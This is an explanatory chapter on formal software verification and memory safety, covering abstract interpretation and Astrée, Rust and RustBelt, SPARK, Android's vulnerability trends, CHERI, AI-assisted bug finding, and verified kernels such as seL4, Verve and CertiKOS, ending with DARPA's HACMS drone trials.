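The theorem assumes unlimited memory, while a real computer has only finitely many states. This difference helps very little in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible states.

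Rice's theorem implies that every automatic method fails on some programs, but these may be programs that nobody wants to write. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to verify. The binary search proof still holds, and programmers can deliberately write code that is easy to verify. The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about a particular neural network. A single pass through a network takes a fixed number of steps on one of finitely many inputs, so the obstacle to such proofs is size.

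No method can be automatic, sound and exact for all programs. Proof assistants need people to guide the proofs. Model checking is automatic, sound and exact, but only for models small enough to explore, and someone usually has to write the model. Bounded model checking is not sound for runs longer than its limit. Many commercial bug-finders are unsound and report only the most likely errors. Abstract interpretation is inexact, so it sometimes warns about errors that cannot happen.

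### Calculating with intervals

Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed abstract interpretation in the 1970s. The simplest kind of analyser keeps, for each variable, an interval that contains every value the variable could have. Adding [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d]. Where two paths through the program meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that contains both paths' intervals.

In this program, x counts up from 0 to 100 while y counts down:

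```
x := 0;  y := 100
while x < 100 do
    z := 1000 / y
    x := x + 1;  y := y − 1
```

The analyser looks for an interval that contains x every time the program reaches the top of the loop. It starts with [0, 0]. After one pass x can also be 1, so the interval becomes [0, 1], and after another pass it becomes [0, 2]. Continuing like this would take 100 passes here, and would never end for a loop that runs forever.

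*Widening* speeds this up by guessing. The upper bound rose from 0 to 1, so the analyser replaces it with infinity and gets [0, ∞). It then checks the guess. The loop's condition lets only values in [0, 99] into the body, adding 1 gives [1, 100], and including the starting value gives [0, 100]. This lies inside [0, ∞), so the guess is a true invariant, though imprecise. *Narrowing* then replaces the infinite bound with the one just calculated, which gives [0, 100]. Another pass leaves this unchanged, so the analyser has found the invariant 0 ≤ x ≤ 100 automatically. When the loop stops, x is at least 100, so it must be exactly 100.

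The analyser does worse with y. The interval starts as [100, 100] and becomes [99, 100], so widening gives (−∞, 100]. Narrowing can't improve this, because the loop's condition doesn't involve y. The interval contains 0, so the analyser warns that 1000 / y may divide by zero. This is a false alarm, because in every real run y equals 100 − x and is at least 1 whenever the division happens. The analyser misses this because separate intervals for x and y don't record how the two are related.

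*Octagons* are a richer kind of set that also records bounds on the sum and difference of two variables. Here x + y starts at 100 and stays there, because each pass adds 1 to x and takes 1 from y. Inside the loop x is at most 99, so y is at least 1 and the alarm disappears. Octagons take more time and memory than intervals, so analysers usually apply them to small groups of related variables. Researchers also pass intervals through the layers of neural networks to bound the networks' outputs.

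### Astrée and the Airbus flight-control code

Even a low rate of false alarms can make an analyser useless for verification. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives the example of a program with 100,000 operations, where a rate of 1 per cent means 1,000 alarms for people to investigate. Astrée, which researchers there began in 2001, reduces false alarms by specialising in control software that repeatedly reads sensors, calculates and sends out commands. It tries to prove that a C program has no run-time errors, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow or the use of an array position that doesn't exist.

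*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes an analyser that at first raised 1,200 false alarms on a program of 132,000 lines. Blanchet and colleagues traced the alarms to their causes, added new kinds of sets to the analyser, and reduced the number to 11. In November 2003 the analyser, Astrée, proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines, had no run-time errors. The proof took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC. Blanchet and colleagues had rejected model checking for this kind of code because writing an accurate model could take longer than writing the program and could easily introduce mistakes.

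In *Astrée*, the Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris describe using the tool on another control program, of about 200,000 lines. Each run took about six hours, and the first raised 467 alarms. Many came from a function whose calculated ranges grew by a factor of 200 or more. Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often, which left 327 alarms. Many of these came from a function that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. The entries always differed, but Astrée had merged the cases for different positions in the table and so calculated that the difference might be zero. The engineers set it to analyse each position separately, and 11 alarms remained.

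At least one of the 11 alarms was real. The code checked that two hardware registers each held at least 25, then read them again and divided by their sum. The values could change between the two readings, so the sum could be zero. Delmas and Souyris eventually reduced the alarms to zero. They had to investigate every one, because Astrée assumes that a program stops at its first error. If a write to an invalid array position could corrupt another variable, Astrée warns about the write but not about the damage it might cause later.

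Later versions handled larger programs. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, by Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, reports no false alarms on two families of flight software, with programs of 100,000 to a million lines that took 2 to 53 hours to analyze. Developing the analyzer for the first family took three years. Software for docking a European spacecraft had only 14,000 lines, but the analyzer still needed new kinds of sets to handle its calculations with rotations.

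Astrée's results depend on the input ranges its users give it. A sound analyser given Ariane 4's velocities as the input range could have passed the conversion that destroyed Ariane 5. Astrée also checks functional correctness only if someone writes the required properties into the program, so a program it proves free of run-time errors may still steer an aircraft the wrong way.

The tool also covers only part of C. It excludes recursion and programs that request memory while running, which rules out most desktop software. Programs whose parts run at the same time are even harder to analyse. *INS*, a project description from the French national research agency (ANR), reports that after four years a successor called AstréeA could analyse 1.6 million lines of such Airbus software, but with many alarms.

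## Programming languages that rule out classes of error

C is hard to analyse partly because it lets programmers do almost anything with memory. Other languages forbid the most dangerous operations, and their compilers check every program against these rules before it runs. The check has to be automatic, so by Rice's theorem it cannot be both sound and exact. Language designers choose soundness, so the compiler will reject some correct programs.

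The oldest rules of this kind concern types. A variable's type is the kind of data it holds, such as a number or text. In a type-safe language, no program can treat data of one type as another, for example by using someone's age as a memory address. C has types, but programmers can override them, and the language doesn't stop a program from reading or writing past the end of an array.

### Two memory errors in C

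This C code stores a user's name next to a number that records whether the user is an administrator:

```
struct { char name[8]; int is_admin; } user = { "", 0 };
strcpy(user.name, input);
if (user.is_admin) show_all_accounts();
```

The function `strcpy` copies characters until it reaches a zero byte that marks the end of the text, without checking whether they fit. Suppose the input is eight As followed by a B. The As fill `name`, and on a typical computer the B lands in the first byte of `is_admin`. The character code for B is 66, so `is_admin` is no longer zero and the program shows the accounts. This error is called a *buffer overflow*. In other programs, attackers have used longer inputs to overwrite the address of the next instruction and take control of the machine.

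A *use-after-free* involves memory that the program has already given back:

```
int *p = malloc(sizeof(int));    // p points to a new cell
free(p);                         // the program releases the cell
int *q = malloc(sizeof(int));    // q often gets the same cell
*q = 0;
*p = 1;                          // this can change q's data to 1
```

If the cell at `q` records a user's permissions, the last line grants them. The two conflicting lines may be thousands of lines apart in a real program, and the program may work for years if the memory allocator rarely reuses that cell so soon.

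Languages such as Java and Python prevent both errors. They check every array position while the program runs, and a *garbage collector* releases memory only when the program can no longer reach it. The collector takes time and extra memory, and it can interrupt the program at inconvenient times, so programmers kept using C and C++ for operating systems and small devices.

### Ownership, borrowing and lifetimes in Rust

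Rust, which reached its first stable version in 2015, prevents use-after-free without a garbage collector. Every value has one owner, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner goes out of use. Assigning a list to another variable moves the ownership:

```
let a = vec![1, 2, 3];
let b = a;
println!("{}", a[0]);            // error: b now owns the list
```

If both variables owned the list, the program would release the same memory twice. Code can also *borrow* a value by taking a reference to it. At any moment a value can have any number of references that only read it, or a single one that can change it, but not both:

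```
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(4);                       // error: first still refers to v
println!("{}", first);
```

Adding a fourth element may require more room than the list has. The program would then copy the list elsewhere and release the old memory, which `first` would still point to. If the programmer deletes the last line, the compiler accepts the rest, because nothing uses `first` after the list changes.

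A *lifetime* is the part of the program during which a reference must stay valid. The compiler rejects any reference that could outlive its value:

```
let r;
{
    let x = 5;
    r = &x;                      // error: x does not live long enough
}
println!("{}", r);
```

When a function returns a reference, its declaration may have to state which argument the result borrows from. The compiler can then check each function using only the declarations of the functions it calls. The rules resemble those of separation logic, but the compiler applies them automatically. The rules also stop two threads from changing the same data at once without coordination.

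Rust still checks most array positions at run time. Trying to use a position outside the array makes the program *panic*, which prevents a buffer overflow but normally stops the thread.

### Unsafe blocks and the RustBelt proof

Rust's compiler rejects a program that borrows `v[0]` and `v[1]` at the same time to modify them, even though they are different cells. The standard library has a function that makes this possible by splitting a list into two non-overlapping parts, but part of that function's code has to be in an *unsafe* block.

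An unsafe block permits a few extra operations, such as following a raw pointer, which the compiler doesn't track, or calling a function written in C, but the compiler's other checks still apply. Operating systems can't avoid unsafe code, because they have to control hardware. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Reviewers sometimes have to check safe code too, because if safe code elsewhere in a library records the wrong length for a list, an unsafe block that relies on that length can read past the end.

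In 2018, the RustBelt project, led by Derek Dreyer, published a proof of the conditions under which such libraries are safe. The researchers used a form of separation logic in Rocq to give each Rust type a precise meaning. For example, a variable that owns a cell has the exclusive right to use it. They proved that code obeying the ownership and borrowing rules never violates these meanings. For a library with unsafe blocks, someone has to prove separately that each function behaves as its declared type requires. Any program that has no unsafe blocks of its own and uses only libraries verified this way is then free of memory errors and data races (conflicting, uncoordinated accesses to the same memory by different threads).

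The team proved this for several standard libraries, including ones for sharing and locking data, and found a bug in the declarations for locks. A later version of the proof, with a more realistic model of how processors order memory operations, exposed a data race in a library for sharing data between threads. Both versions cover only a simplified core of Rust, and each new library that uses unsafe code needs its own proof. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* also points out that nobody has verified the Rust compiler.

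### SPARK and the absence of run-time errors

A software crash on a phone is better than silent corruption, but on a rocket it can be just as dangerous. Ariane 5's guidance software was written in Ada, which has run-time checks, and one of those checks triggered the guidance system's shutdown.

SPARK is a subset of Ada whose tools can prove in advance that no such check will ever fail. A programmer can declare that a speed lies between 0 and 300, and add preconditions and loop invariants where the tools need them. Like Dafny, the tools generate a proof obligation for every division, conversion, array access or other calculation that could go wrong, and pass these to SMT solvers. They would flag the sum low + high in the binary search unless the programmer had limited the size of the array. They would also have required a proof that the number converted on Ariane 5 fits into 16 bits, but only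 for the range of velocities that the programmers assumed.

This stronger guarantee requires programmers to write more annotations. SPARK long excluded pointers, but its designers later allowed them under ownership rules similar to Rust's. Users can also prove functional correctness for selected parts of a program, but many prove only the absence of run-time errors, which requires much less specification.

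### What happened on Android

Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Memory safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 that year to 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown. The number rose slightly in 2023, and Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) projected 36 for 2024, based on a count of 27 by September. Memory safety vulnerabilities made up 76 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024. Vander Stoep reports that their share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

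Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. The number of vulnerabilities could fall anyway because they are concentrated in new code. If vulnerabilities last λ years on average before someone finds and fixes them, a fraction e^(−t/λ) remains after *t* years. With λ = 2.5, which fits Google's experience, new code has e², or about 7.4, times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. A wider study of open-source software implies a factor of 3.4. Google simulated a codebase that doubles every six years and takes ten years to switch its new development to safe languages. The amount of unsafe code grew throughout, but vulnerabilities fell sharply because that code was getting older. Google therefore advises against rewriting everything and concentrates on making new Rust code work with old C++.

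The percentages somewhat exaggerate the improvement because vulnerabilities of other kinds increased. The figures imply about 70 of these in 2019 and about 114 in 2024. If the number had stayed at 70, the memory safety share in 2024 would have been about 34 per cent instead of 24. The fall in the number of memory safety vulnerabilities is better evidence, but Google was also making its existing C and C++ code safer during those years, so the new languages don't account for all of it.

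The share of a program's vulnerabilities that are memory-safety errors is, on its own, weak evidence about its programming language. The file-transfer program curl is written in C, but according to its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14, or 17 per cent, of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl's developers had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November. That share is lower than Android's, although curl has not changed language.

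Comparing vulnerabilities per line is more convincing. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory safety vulnerability, which Google fixed before release, in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. One case is very little data, but even the 95 per cent upper bound is just under one per million lines, about a thousandth of the older rate. The Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its bugs, and it may be used for different tasks. These differences could plausibly make its rate several times lower, but hardly a thousand times lower.

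The vulnerability was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in an image library. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with regions that the program cannot access, so the overflow caused a crash and attackers could not have exploited it. Rust also seems to save work. Android developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and code review took about 25 per cent less time. Many of the developers write both languages, so differences in skill are a less likely explanation.

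It is now less certain that old code will stay comparatively safe, because the estimates of λ are based on vulnerabilities that people found, and AI systems are searching old code much more thoroughly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes bugs in open-source libraries that had gone unnoticed for years. Android's November 2026 updates alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

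### Translating old code or changing the hardware

Old code that is still dangerous can be translated into a safer language. In 2024 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme that aims to automate translation and produce the kind of Rust a skilled developer would write. Simpler translators turn every C pointer into a raw pointer, so the result is full of unsafe blocks and hardly safer than the original. A good translator has to recover facts that C programmers never wrote down, such as which part of the program should release a piece of memory and whether two pointers can refer to the same memory location.

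Language models have made translation much cheaper. In November 2026 a developer published a Rust version of curl that AI agents had produced in a little over three weeks, reportedly for $8,600, turning 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. Stenberg attributes this to curl's excellent documentation and thousands of tests. He also notes that the original project fixed over 200 bugs in the same weeks and that the copy has none of those fixes. Google's security team used AI to move giflib, an image library, to Rust without losing speed, though InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the translation still needed human oversight. Differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new versions on many generated inputs and compares the results, can find differences but can't prove that there are none. *Canonical backs Bristol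 PhD to automate C to Rust translation* (Daws, 2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, is funding a doctorate on translating Ubuntu's security tools.

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, leaves the code in C or C++ but changes what a pointer contains. Besides the address that an ordinary pointer holds, a CHERI pointer, called a *capability*, holds the bounds of the memory it may reach and its permissions, such as to read but not write. The processor checks the bounds and permissions at every access. In the example with the user's name, the compiler can give `strcpy` a capability for just the eight bytes of `name`, and the processor then stops the program when it tries to write a ninth character.

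A program could defeat this if it could forge capabilities, so the hardware keeps a hidden one-bit tag for each one and clears the tag if the program overwrites any part of the capability with ordinary data. Instructions can narrow a capability's bounds or remove permissions but can't add any. Researchers have proved this property in Isabelle for the instruction set of Morello, a prototype processor that Arm released in 2022.

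Most C code needs few changes to run on CHERI, though it has to be recompiled, and pointers take up twice as much memory. Bounds alone don't stop a use-after-free, because the old capability still has valid bounds. Before reusing released memory, the system has to find and disable any capabilities that still point to it. The main obstacle is that CHERI requires new processors, whereas Rust programs run on existing ones. CHERI also detects errors only when they happen, so the program usually still crashes.

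### Errors that remain

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from rules specific to one program, such as that each voter can vote only once. Memory safety is universal, so language designers can build it in. They can't anticipate each program's own rules, so a Rust program that counts someone's vote twice can still compile.

Programmers can express some rules as types. For example, if unverified and verified email addresses have different types, the compiler can reject any code that would send a password to an unverified address. Microsoft's experimental operating system Singularity used language safety to isolate programs from one another. Rules about quantities or long sequences of events usually need a proof and a verifier such as Verus, and AI systems increasingly write these proofs.

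*Logic bugs*, which break a program's own rules, are also harder to detect automatically, because the program often carries on normally and returns a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of finding them with a language model. The test set consisted of 21 known bugs from four projects. Eight were in image-png, a library written in Rust. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the faulty source code and had to produce an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently. In half of the trials it also received the invariant that the bug violated. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS*, gives the results:

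| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing (running many generated inputs) | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution (solving for inputs that reach a given point) | 0 | 13 in review, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |

The sample is small, and the researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the invariant. But with informal proofs, the model found fewer than half of the bugs without the invariant and all of them with it, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working out what the program was supposed to do. Newer models are better at this. In code review without the invariants, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 of the bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

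In separate tests, the researchers found previously unknown logic bugs in macOS and in the Linux component that checks small programs before they run inside the operating system's core. They also found one in the Rust compiler, which enforces Rust's rules.

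## Operating systems built to be dependable

Every program, even one proved correct, depends on the operating system beneath it. The operating system's core, the kernel, runs in the processor's most privileged mode. It controls which memory each program may use, switches the processor between programs and manages the hardware. Nothing restricts the kernel, so any fault in it can undermine the rest of the system, as Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) point out in *seL4*.

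According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, which Ng quotes in *Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, the 2024 outage began when an update supplied 21 input fields to software that expected 20, and the software read memory out of bounds. Because the software ran inside the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole computer.

Linux and Windows keep most device drivers, file systems and network code in the kernel, which makes it millions of lines long. In *Verification and seL4*, Heiser (2019) recounts a 2001 study that found a high density of bugs in Linux, especially in drivers. A *microkernel* contains little more than the code that has to run in privileged mode. Drivers and services run outside it as separate programs, so a driver can crash without corrupting anything else. This design is slower because reading a file requires the application, the file system and the disk driver to send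 each other messages, and the processor has to switch between them each time.

### Singularity: isolation by programming language

In 2003 Microsoft Research started Singularity, an experimental microkernel system whose designers put dependability ahead of speed and compatibility. Most operating systems isolate programs with hardware, which checks on every memory access whether the running program may use that address. Singularity relied instead on memory-safe languages, mainly a version of C# called Sing#. A program in such a language can't make up an address, so it can't reach another program's data even if both share one address space and run in privileged mode.

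Hunt and Larus, in *Singularity*, call a program isolated in this way a software-isolated process. They compared the cost of basic operations, in processor cycles, with that on other systems running on the same type of machine:

| Operation | Singularity | FreeBSD | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to the kernel | 80 | 878 | 437 | 627 |
| Message to another process and back | 1,040 | 13,300 | 5,800 | 6,340 |
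| Creating a process | 388,000 | 1,030,000 | 719,000 | 5,380,000 |

These systems differ in many ways, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from hardware isolation. To find out, Hunt and Larus ran a benchmark on Singularity and turned on hardware protection step by step. A client read files through a file system and a disk driver, each in its own process. Turning on the hardware's address translation slowed the benchmark by 6.3 per cent. The slowdown rose to 18.9 per cent when the client had its own address space, 33 per cent when it also ran in unprivileged mode, and 37.7 per cent when all three processes were isolated this way. The run-time checks that safe code needs, such as those on array positions, had an overhead of less than 5 per cent.

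Hunt and Larus acknowledge that this may be a worst case, because the three processes communicate so much. Most PC processors of the time also had to discard their stored address translations whenever they switched address spaces. Many later ones don't, so the gap is probably smaller now.

Processes in Singularity shared no writable memory. A process sent data by handing over ownership of a block of memory, much as an assignment in Rust moves a value, so even large messages needed no copying. Each channel between two processes had a *contract* that listed the permitted messages and their order. In the contract for a network driver, for example, the driver first describes its device. The client then registers for events and proposes settings, which the driver accepts or rejects. The client can start sending and receiving packets only after the driver has accepted the settings.

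A verifier checked programs against these contracts before they ran. It was not ready until almost a year after the team had written the first network code and web server, and until then the team's programmers doubted that contracts were worth the trouble. Within seconds, the verifier found a bug that had been in the web server for most of that time. The programmer had not allowed for a message reporting that no data had arrived.

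Singularity also *sealed* its processes, so a process couldn't load or generate new code after it started. Analysis tools could therefore examine all the code a process would ever run. A plug-in had to run in its own process, where its failure couldn't corrupt the host program. Every program came with a *manifest* that listed its code, the resources it needed and the channels it used. When someone installed a driver, the system could use the manifest to check that the driver wouldn't access hardware that another driver was using.

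This isolation depended on the verifier, the compiler and the garbage collector. A compiler bug could turn safe source code into unsafe machine code, and the garbage collector was written in an unsafe variant of Sing#. Hunt and Larus therefore still saw hardware protection as a useful second barrier.

### Verve: a safe system on a small verified core

Verve, a later research system, removed the compiler from the trusted base. Its kernel is written in C# and compiled to *typed assembly language*, which is machine code annotated with types (Yang and Hawblitzel, *Safe to the Last Instruction*). A separate checker uses the annotations to confirm that the machine code is type-safe, so a compiler bug can't introduce an unsafe instruction unnoticed.

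This checker can't verify some operations, including garbage collection, switching between threads and controlling devices. Yang and Hawblitzel put these in a core called the Nucleus, which has 20 functions and about 1,500 instructions. They wrote preconditions, postconditions and invariants for it, and an SMT solver proved that it meets its specification. Checking everything took 272 seconds, so they could redesign a feature and verify it again in days. The whole system took two people nine person-months.

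Verve's guarantee is narrower than functional correctness of a whole kernel. The C# part, which includes the scheduler, is only type-safe, so it could starve a program of processor time without violating anything Yang and Hawblitzel proved. They did not prove termination either. Verve ran on one processor, lacked the standard C# library and ignored interrupts while it collected garbage. Switching to another thread and back took 216 cycles, compared with 2,390 on Linux, but Linux does far more.

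The bugs that did appear came from unverified code. An unverified debugger caused so many problems that Yang and Hawblitzel removed it. After that, they encountered only one bug that broke the guarantees. The linker, a trusted tool that combines pieces of machine code into one program, had left wrong addresses in a table, which made the garbage collector fail.

Neither system became a product. Microsoft developed Singularity's design into another operating system, Midori, which for a time ran Microsoft's natural-language search service for the West Coast and Asia but was never released commercially. In *A Tale of Three Safeties*, Duffy (2015), a former leader of the project, considers Midori's biggest contribution to be showing that a whole operating system and its applications can be written in safe code without losing performance. Microsoft moved the teams to other work between 2012 and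 2014. In *Blogging about Midori*, Duffy (2015) says that the decisions about Midori's technology were not made entirely for technical or even commercial reasons, and regrets that the team didn't make the code public from the start. Verve remained a prototype, but a later verified system, Ironclad, reused its garbage collector.

### seL4 and its capabilities

The microkernel seL4, from the Australian research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales, uses hardware to isolate programs and can run programs written in any language. In 2009 it had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code meets a full specification of the kernel's behaviour, which they believed nobody had done before for a general-purpose kernel. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, had tried in the 1970s. It finished about 20 per cent of its proofs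 in five person-years, and the simplifications it needed made its kernel ten times slower.

A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a piece of memory or a message port, only if it holds a *capability* for that object. A capability is a token that programs can't forge, as in CHERI, but the seL4 kernel keeps the tokens and programs refer to them by number. If a camera driver has capabilities only for the camera's registers and a port to one other program, an attacker who takes over the driver can send that program false pictures but can't read files or use the network.

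Capabilities also control the kernel's own use of memory. Free memory starts as *untyped* capabilities, which authorised programs divide up and turn into threads, page tables and other objects. Because these programs decide how to allocate memory, Klein and colleagues had to prove only that the kernel's mechanism works, not that the programs allocate memory sensibly.

Reusing memory is dangerous because an old reference to it would cause a use-after-free inside the kernel. The kernel uses a tree to record which capabilities came from which. Klein and colleagues proved that every object in use has a capability, and that a capability for an object inside an untyped region descends from that region's capability. So if an untyped capability has no descendants, its memory contains no objects in use. The kernel can check for descendants by comparing a single pointer, without searching the whole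 memory.

### From the specification to the C code

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel by refinement. The first is an abstract specification of what each operation does, in which the scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or none. The second is an executable specification, which the team generated from a prototype written in Haskell. Its scheduler searches queues for the ready thread with the highest priority. The third is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand for speed. Klein and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code does nothing that the abstract specification forbids.

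The proof covers any behavior by the programs running on the kernel, including malicious behavior. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never loops forever and can't be subverted by badly formed requests.

The team designed the kernel to make the proof easier. All device drivers except the timer's run outside it. The kernel keeps interrupts off most of the time and checks for pending ones at a few chosen points, which greatly reduces the number of interleavings to consider. The C code avoids features such as `goto` and calls through function pointers.

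Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Nine of those 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries, and Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. Most of the proof work went into more than 150 invariants, which every kernel operation has to preserve.

Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects that used the kernel and work on porting it to x86 processors had uncovered 16 defects there. Verification found another 144. Most were typing mistakes, misread specifications or missed updates. For example, the interrupt controller reports "no interrupt" with the value 0xFF, but in one place the code compared the result with zero. Verification of the more abstract levels had already caught the deeper design errors.

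De Millo and colleagues feared that any small change could mean starting a proof again, while Maurer expected most of the proof to survive. Either can be right, depending on the change. One new system call took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. A single-use capability for replying to messages changed less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions the team had relied on throughout the kernel.

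### From C to machine code and security

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. Researchers later used automatic tools to prove that the compiled machine code does what the C code does, first on 32-bit Arm processors. Heiser (2021) announced the same result for 64-bit RISC-V in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*. These proofs remove the need to trust the compiler, without requiring a verified compiler such as CompCert.

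Two further security proofs cover *integrity*, which means a program can't modify data without authorisation, and *confidentiality*, which means it can't learn information without authorisation. Both depend on how the developers set up the system. If they give two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will let each program modify the other's data.

Confidentiality also depends on the scheduler, because a program could signal a secret by how much processor time it uses. Developers therefore group programs into domains, each with fixed periods of processor time. Until recently this timetable was part of the kernel and could not change while the system ran. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs, has verified a more flexible version, which lets a system give virtual machines long periods while they start up and then switch to shorter ones.

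Each proof covers only particular versions of the kernel. Proofcraft completed two important ones in 2026. On 29 June it announced functional correctness on RISC-V for the mixed-criticality version, which lets critical and less critical real-time tasks share a processor safely. On 21 August it announced confidentiality on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture. The table combines these results with the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*:

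| Version of seL4 | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (one board) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, August 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Announced in 2021, not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes, June 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

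The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what has to be true for the proofs to hold:

- About 340 lines of assembly code, which handle entering and leaving the kernel and direct access to hardware, are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and stored address translations correctly.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel correctly and leaves it in the right starting state.
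- The team identified every condition that the kernel's own memory accesses need in order to behave normally. Isabelle can't check that none is missing.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly. Otherwise, a faulty driver could make one overwrite the kernel.
- For confidentiality, information flows only through channels in the hardware model. The model leaves out timing, so a program might still work out a secret from how long an operation takes.

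Where no proof covers the machine code, users also have to trust the compiler.

The record since 2009 suggests that the proofs work and that their assumptions matter. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. In the same period, developers found defects in unverified versions, such as the multicore version, and small defects in every kind of code that the proofs assume is correct. The project reported these results itself, but the contrast is persuasive because both kinds of code come from the same project and its developers run hundreds of tests on every change.

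### CertiKOS: layers and several processors

A change to one part of seL4 can affect proofs throughout the kernel because the invariants connect so many parts. CertiKOS, from Zhong Shao's group at Yale University, divides the kernel into thin layers, which include, from the bottom up, memory allocation, page tables and processes. Each layer has a specification, and proofs about the layer above use only that specification. Developers can therefore rewrite one layer's code without changing the proofs about other layers, as long as the new code still meets the specification.

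*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that an early version had about 2,000 lines of code, took one person-year and 18,500 lines of proof, and slowed most of the benchmarks by a factor of less than two. It was a research prototype, so these figures may be low partly because it did so little.

Layers also help with *concurrency*, which arises when several processor cores run the kernel at once. One core can then change shared data between any two steps of another, and the number of possible orderings of the cores' steps grows very quickly. In 2016 the Yale group published a verified kernel in which cores share data protected by many separate locks. The group specified what other cores may do to the shared data, verified each core's code under that assumption, and then proved that every core keeps to those limits. Proofcraft is taking a simpler approach with seL4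 by extending its proofs to systems that run a separate copy of the kernel on each core.

Another approach is to make the kernel simpler still. *Hyperkernel*, by Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues, presents a kernel interface that needs no unbounded loops or recursion, so a solver can do most of the proof automatically.

### HACMS: verified software in the air

The US defence research agency DARPA tested these ideas on vehicles in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). Fisher and colleagues describe work on a quadcopter with open-source software and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A *red team* of professional attackers had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore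 its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, including the flight control and radio code, in Ivory, a small language that produces memory-safe C. They proved that the software was memory-safe, that it rejected every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that it would eventually act on every valid message that reached the quadcopter. After 16 months, the red team had another six weeks with the source code and could not break in by radio.

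It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, so authenticating messages would probably have prevented the first hijacking even without a proof. The next trial is better evidence for isolation. Engineers added a second computer that ran seL4 with two partitions, one for critical software and one for Linux with an unverified camera application. They set up the Little Bird similarly. The red team received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition.

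After six weeks, the red team had not escaped from the Linux partition or disrupted the operation of the quadcopter or the Little Bird. It also attacked from inside that partition during a quadcopter flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. In the Little Bird's flight test, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

In the last phase, engineers added a verified monitor that keeps a vehicle inside a set area, whatever its other software does. Malicious software could not make the helicopter leave the area, whether it arrived on a camera or a maintenance worker loaded it.

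The trials left out attacks that required physical access, and researchers assumed the hardware was correct. Radio jamming could still cut a vehicle off from its operator. Nobody verified Linux or the camera application. Researchers proved most of the flight software memory-safe but not functionally correct, so it could still have steered badly. DARPA staff helped write this account of DARPA's own programme. The red team's failure in six weeks of testing is strong evidence, but a longer or better-funded effort might have found a flaw.

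### What the designs gave up, and where seL4 runs

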